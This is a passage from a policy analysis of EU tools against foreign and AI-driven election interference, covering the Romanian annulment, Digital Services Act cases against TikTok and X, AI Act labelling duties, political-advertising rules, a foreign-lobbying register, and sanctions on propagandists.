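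Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, who missed the runoff. To show that TikTok manipulation put Georgescu in the runoff, one would have to show that it won him a large part of that margin. View counts can't establish this, and the Court did not try to establish it.

In the Court's defence, the election code required disclosure of who paid for campaign material, whether or not the money was foreign, so the judges could find a violation without proving that Russia directed the campaign. They also had very little time, since the vote was two days away, and the winner would have served for five years. But a breach of funding rules would normally lead to a fine or a prosecution, and annulment seemed necessary because of the suspicion of foreign interference.

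Georgescu still had supporters after the annulment. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, and another hard-right candidate, George Simion, won its first round, as EU Law Radar notes. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, then won the runoff. An earlier, smaller response, such as labelling the paid videos while voters were still deciding, would have been much easier to justify than annulling the election.

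### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to elections and public debate. The Act specifically mentions manipulation through fake accounts and automation. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as changing what its feed recommends, searching harder for persona networks or putting prominent labels on deepfakes. Independent auditors check its compliance every year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

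Large platforms must also keep a public archive of advertisements that shows the content, the intended audience and who paid, as Brussels Signal's *European Commission says TikTok violates Digital Services Act risking mega fine* (2025) explains. They must let researchers access publicly visible data and, after vetting, some internal data. This gives people outside the company a chance to find the next operation like Doppelganger without waiting for a tip from an intelligence agency.

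In the Meliorator case, American prosecutors had to trace a domain to a buyer linked to the FSB. A European regulator could ask X how many such networks it had found, what it had done about them and why 968 accounts stayed up for so long. The answers would matter just as much if the operator were a marketing firm or a domestic party, which is an advantage in a case like Romania's, where investigators may never agree on who was responsible. Britain's platform duty, by contrast, depends on evidence that a post amounts to a crime.

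The Act's rules for platforms generally do not cover private messages, so the false nurse who chats with 10,000 people one at a time would escape most of those rules. A campaign on a service with fewer than 45 million users would also escape most of them, because smaller platforms have lighter duties. Telegram, one of the services named in the Romanian files, said at the time that it was below that threshold. National regulators usually supervise these smaller platforms.

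A more basic objection is that "systemic risk" is vague, so a company that fears a large fine may remove lawful opinions. The Act does not require platforms to remove lawful posts or to monitor everything their users say, and users can appeal against removals. But most of the pressure on platforms comes from what the Commission considers adequate, and the Commission is a political body. It has not yet published its reasons in a case about elections, which would help companies and users see where the limits are.

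### The Commission's cases against TikTok and X

In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the European Commission announced on 17 December 2024 that TikTok may have failed to assess and reduce risks to elections. The case concerns manipulation of TikTok's recommendations and TikTok's handling of paid political content. The Commission also questioned how well TikTok had dealt with risks specific to a country and its language. According to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), the Commission used the declassified notes as well as TikTok's own risk assessments, answers to questions and internal documents. The American officials who enforce FARA cannot demand such documents from a suspected agent without going to court.

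Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, distinguishes two speeds of enforcement under the Act: patient analysis of systemic risks and a hurried response to a political crisis. The Commission opened its case quickly but has been slow to finish it. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes two Romanian members of the European Parliament who called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy". According to Hodea, a Commission spokesman said in October 2026 that officials were also examining other European elections for evidence of how TikTok handles manipulation.

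An open case can still change a company's behaviour. TikTok improved its detection and labelling of political accounts and announced a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections. A Commission spokesman called the company "extremely cooperative" in February 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). But the case has not produced a decision that other companies could follow on how much a platform must do before an election. A preliminary finding against TikTok's feed in November 2026 concerned mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

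The Commission did finish a case against X in December 2025, imposing a €120 million fine, the first under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the violations: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its advertising archive was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted data.

Each of these failings helps a covert operator. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that anyone could buy the mark without a meaningful identity check. An operator could therefore make a persona look verified by buying a subscription. The other two failings made such deception harder for outsiders to notice. The same investigation also covered whether X had done enough against information manipulation itself, but the Commission had not decided that question when it announced the fine.

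In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and data-access problems (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the results should be visible in January 2027.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to join the case on their side, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that legislating to protect its citizens is the EU's "sovereign right". The platforms that foreign operators use to reach Europeans are mostly American, so enforcement now also depends on how much conflict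 with the US government the Commission will tolerate.

### Who must mark AI-made content

The EU's AI Act instead puts disclosure duties on those who make and use AI systems. Article 50 distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it for anything other than a personal, non-professional purpose. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments delayed one of the duties for older systems.

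| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | From 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | From 2 August 2026 for new systems, and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | From 2 August 2026 |
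| Disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | From 2 August 2026 |

Sidley (2026) dates the political agreement on the delay to 7 May. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission adopted guidelines on 20 July and has published a voluntary code of practice on marking. COBALT adds that content already in circulation before August does not have to be marked. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL, 2026).

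On paper, these rules cover much of what an AI-run campaign does. A company like GoLaxy that sold its personas for use in Europe would have to design them to disclose that they were AI, which would ruin the product. The makers of a video like the one attacking Talarico would have to say it was a deepfake. The rules apply even to operators outside the EU if people inside it use the output.

The text rule exempts articles that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A registered firm like Clock Tower X could probably use this exemption, because it puts its name on its websites. Storm-1516 would have more trouble, since it hides who is responsible. The AI prompts left in its French articles also suggest that nobody reviewed those articles very carefully.

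But a hostile operator has no reason to comply, and European authorities would struggle to collect a fine in Russia. A military unit might even argue that it is exempt, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

The duty on providers is more promising because it does not rely on the operator's honesty. If a Russian agency makes a video with a commercial European or American AI system, the file should carry a mark that a platform can detect. The agency can try to remove the mark by re-recording the video or having another model rewrite the text. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines and leave out the marking step. Marks will therefore catch lazy operators, who appear in quite a few of the published cases. But the absence of a mark can't show that a video is genuine, and viewers who get used to labels may assume that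 it does.

From 2 December, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems for making "nudified" images of people, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Political deepfakes only need a label. The difference makes sense, because a sexual image made without consent harms the person in it even if it is labelled, while a political deepfake may be satire.

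### Political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label showing its sponsor, the election or law it concerns, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. A linked notice gives further details, including the amount paid. In the three months before an election or referendum, firms may not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU, or to European companies that such sponsors ultimately control. The ban exempts foreigners who live permanently in the EU and are eligible to vote in the election.

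The ban is usefully broader than its American counterpart. A message can count as political advertising if it is designed and likely to influence how people vote, even if it never tells them to vote for or against anyone. The paid videos about Romania's ideal president would probably have qualified, in which case the influencers would have had to label them and find out who the sponsor was.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the regulation took effect, and Meta stopped in October 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty and requirements that were too hard to meet. Their withdrawal closed the most convenient paid route to voters for foreign states, but also for new domestic parties. Campaigns now depend more on unpaid posts and on influencers, whose payments are harder to see. TikTok had banned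 political advertising years before the Romanian election, and the money went to influencers instead.

The regulation mostly doesn't cover unpaid posts. Its definition can include a sponsor's own in-house work, but most duties fall on firms that sell or publish advertising, and no advertising is sold when a false account posts for free. People expressing their own political opinions are rightly exempt, and persona networks are designed to look like such people. The Digital Services Act is still the main tool for dealing with these posts.

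### A register for foreign governments' lobbyists

The EU has no equivalent of FARA, although some member states have lobbying registers. In December 2023 the Commission proposed a directive that would require anyone carrying out "interest representation" for a non-EU government to register. The public would see the country, the annual amounts and the main goals, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*. Diplomats would be exempt. Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions.

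The member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, agreed their own position only on 2 December 2026. Under that position, as described in The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026), lobbyists would register in the country where they are established, and linked national registers would inform the other countries where they plan to work. The country whose officials are targeted would enforce the rules. The Council removed the proposal's upper limits on penalties and will next negotiate with Parliament. Governments will then need time to write the directive into national law, so it will not affect any campaign soon.

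Even if it became law, the proposal would not affect many AI-run campaigns. An agency in Vienna that used AI to send members of Parliament thousands of letters for a foreign ministry would have to register. But the proposal covers economic activity, so it probably excludes unpaid sympathisers. Parliament's definition is about influencing policy, legislation and public decisions, so posts meant to swing an election do not clearly fit it. A contractor in Beijing who runs false accounts could ignore the proposed rules as easily as FARA.

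### The "foreign agent" objection

Many civil society groups fear that the directive will do more harm than good, because governments have used similar laws to silence critics. Russia's 2012 law required non-governmental organisations that received money from abroad and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents". Russia later extended the label to journalists and individuals, who must attach it even to social media posts. Since 2022 the authorities have needed to show only "foreign influence", not foreign money. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that year that the original law violated freedom of association, but by then the law had driven many organisations to close.

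In 2024, Georgia passed a law covering organisations that receive more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad. In 2025 it added a second law that carries prison sentences, which the ruling party presented as a copy of FARA. The wording may be close, but American defendants can rely on independent courts and the First Amendment. A broad definition of "agent" is much more dangerous where the government can expect judges to accept its interpretation.

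The Commission replies that its proposal covers services performed for a foreign government, while the Russian and Georgian laws stigmatise organisations for where their money comes from. A Romanian charity with an American grant would not have to register unless it lobbied on the American government's behalf. The proposal does not use the term "foreign agent", and its first article says that transparency must not create a "climate of distrust" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*). In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Hungarian law requiring foreign-funded groups to register and label themselves was unlawful.

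That answers the charge that the laws are the same, though it doesn't fully answer the worry about how governments will use the directive. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* acknowledges that Parliament's version excludes ordinary civil society work, research, media and general foreign funding. But it warns that vague definitions leave room for misuse when countries write the rules into national law, and that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey could cite the directive as European support for their own "foreign agent" campaigns. They could do so whatever the directive says, and few of their citizens would compare it with their own government's proposals.

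The Council's version makes the problem somewhat worse. The Commission wanted uniform rules partly to stop countries from adopting different ones, but the Council would let governments add their own transparency measures, as long as these do not arbitrarily restrict particular organisations. A government that wanted to harass its critics would argue that its restrictions were not arbitrary, and the critics might wait years for a court to rule against it.

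### Sanctions for information manipulation

The EU can also sanction propagandists directly. In October 2024 it created a sanctions scheme for Russia's "destabilising activities", including information manipulation. By April 2026 the list had 69 people and 19 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* (2026). The EU freezes their assets, forbids Europeans to provide them with money or other economic resources, and bars the listed people from entering the EU.

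The targets of EU sanctions vary widely. In July 2025 the Council listed the state company that runs Russia's broadcasting network, which had helped replace Ukrainian broadcasters in occupied territory, according to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025). The same report says another round covered Russian television presenters. The EU had sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, under an older scheme in July 2023, but the firm was still running the operation when American prosecutors seized its domains fourteen months later.

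EU sanctions can ban the distribution of foreign media, whereas US emergency powers exempt informational materials. In March 2022 the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik altogether. The General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July, mainly because of the channel's role in supporting the invasion of Ukraine. RT has continued to reach Europeans through copies of its websites at new addresses, and a ban on a named broadcaster doesn't stop accounts that hide their connection with it.

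Sanctions are most useful against an AI-run campaign when it depends on European suppliers and helpers. Once the EU lists a contractor, a Dutch hosting company or a French AI company may not serve it. Member states must treat deliberate violations of EU sanctions as crimes, so a man in Lisbon who knowingly keeps the contractor's phones online for pay risks prosecution. As with American sanctions, the contractor can get around these limits by using a false name or its own servers.

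The power is also open to abuse, because ministers can use it without a trial. Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push* reports that in December 2025 the EU sanctioned 12 people and two organisations, including foreign-policy analysts. The 12 included John Mark Dougan, the American linked to Storm-1516, and Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels. The EU accused Baud of spreading pro-Russian propaganda and conspiracy theories; he denies working for Russia. The asset freeze may only inconvenience Dougan, who is in Moscow, but someone who lives in the EU needs official permission to use their own money for rent and food. They can ask the General Court to annul the listing, but the freeze takes effect at once.
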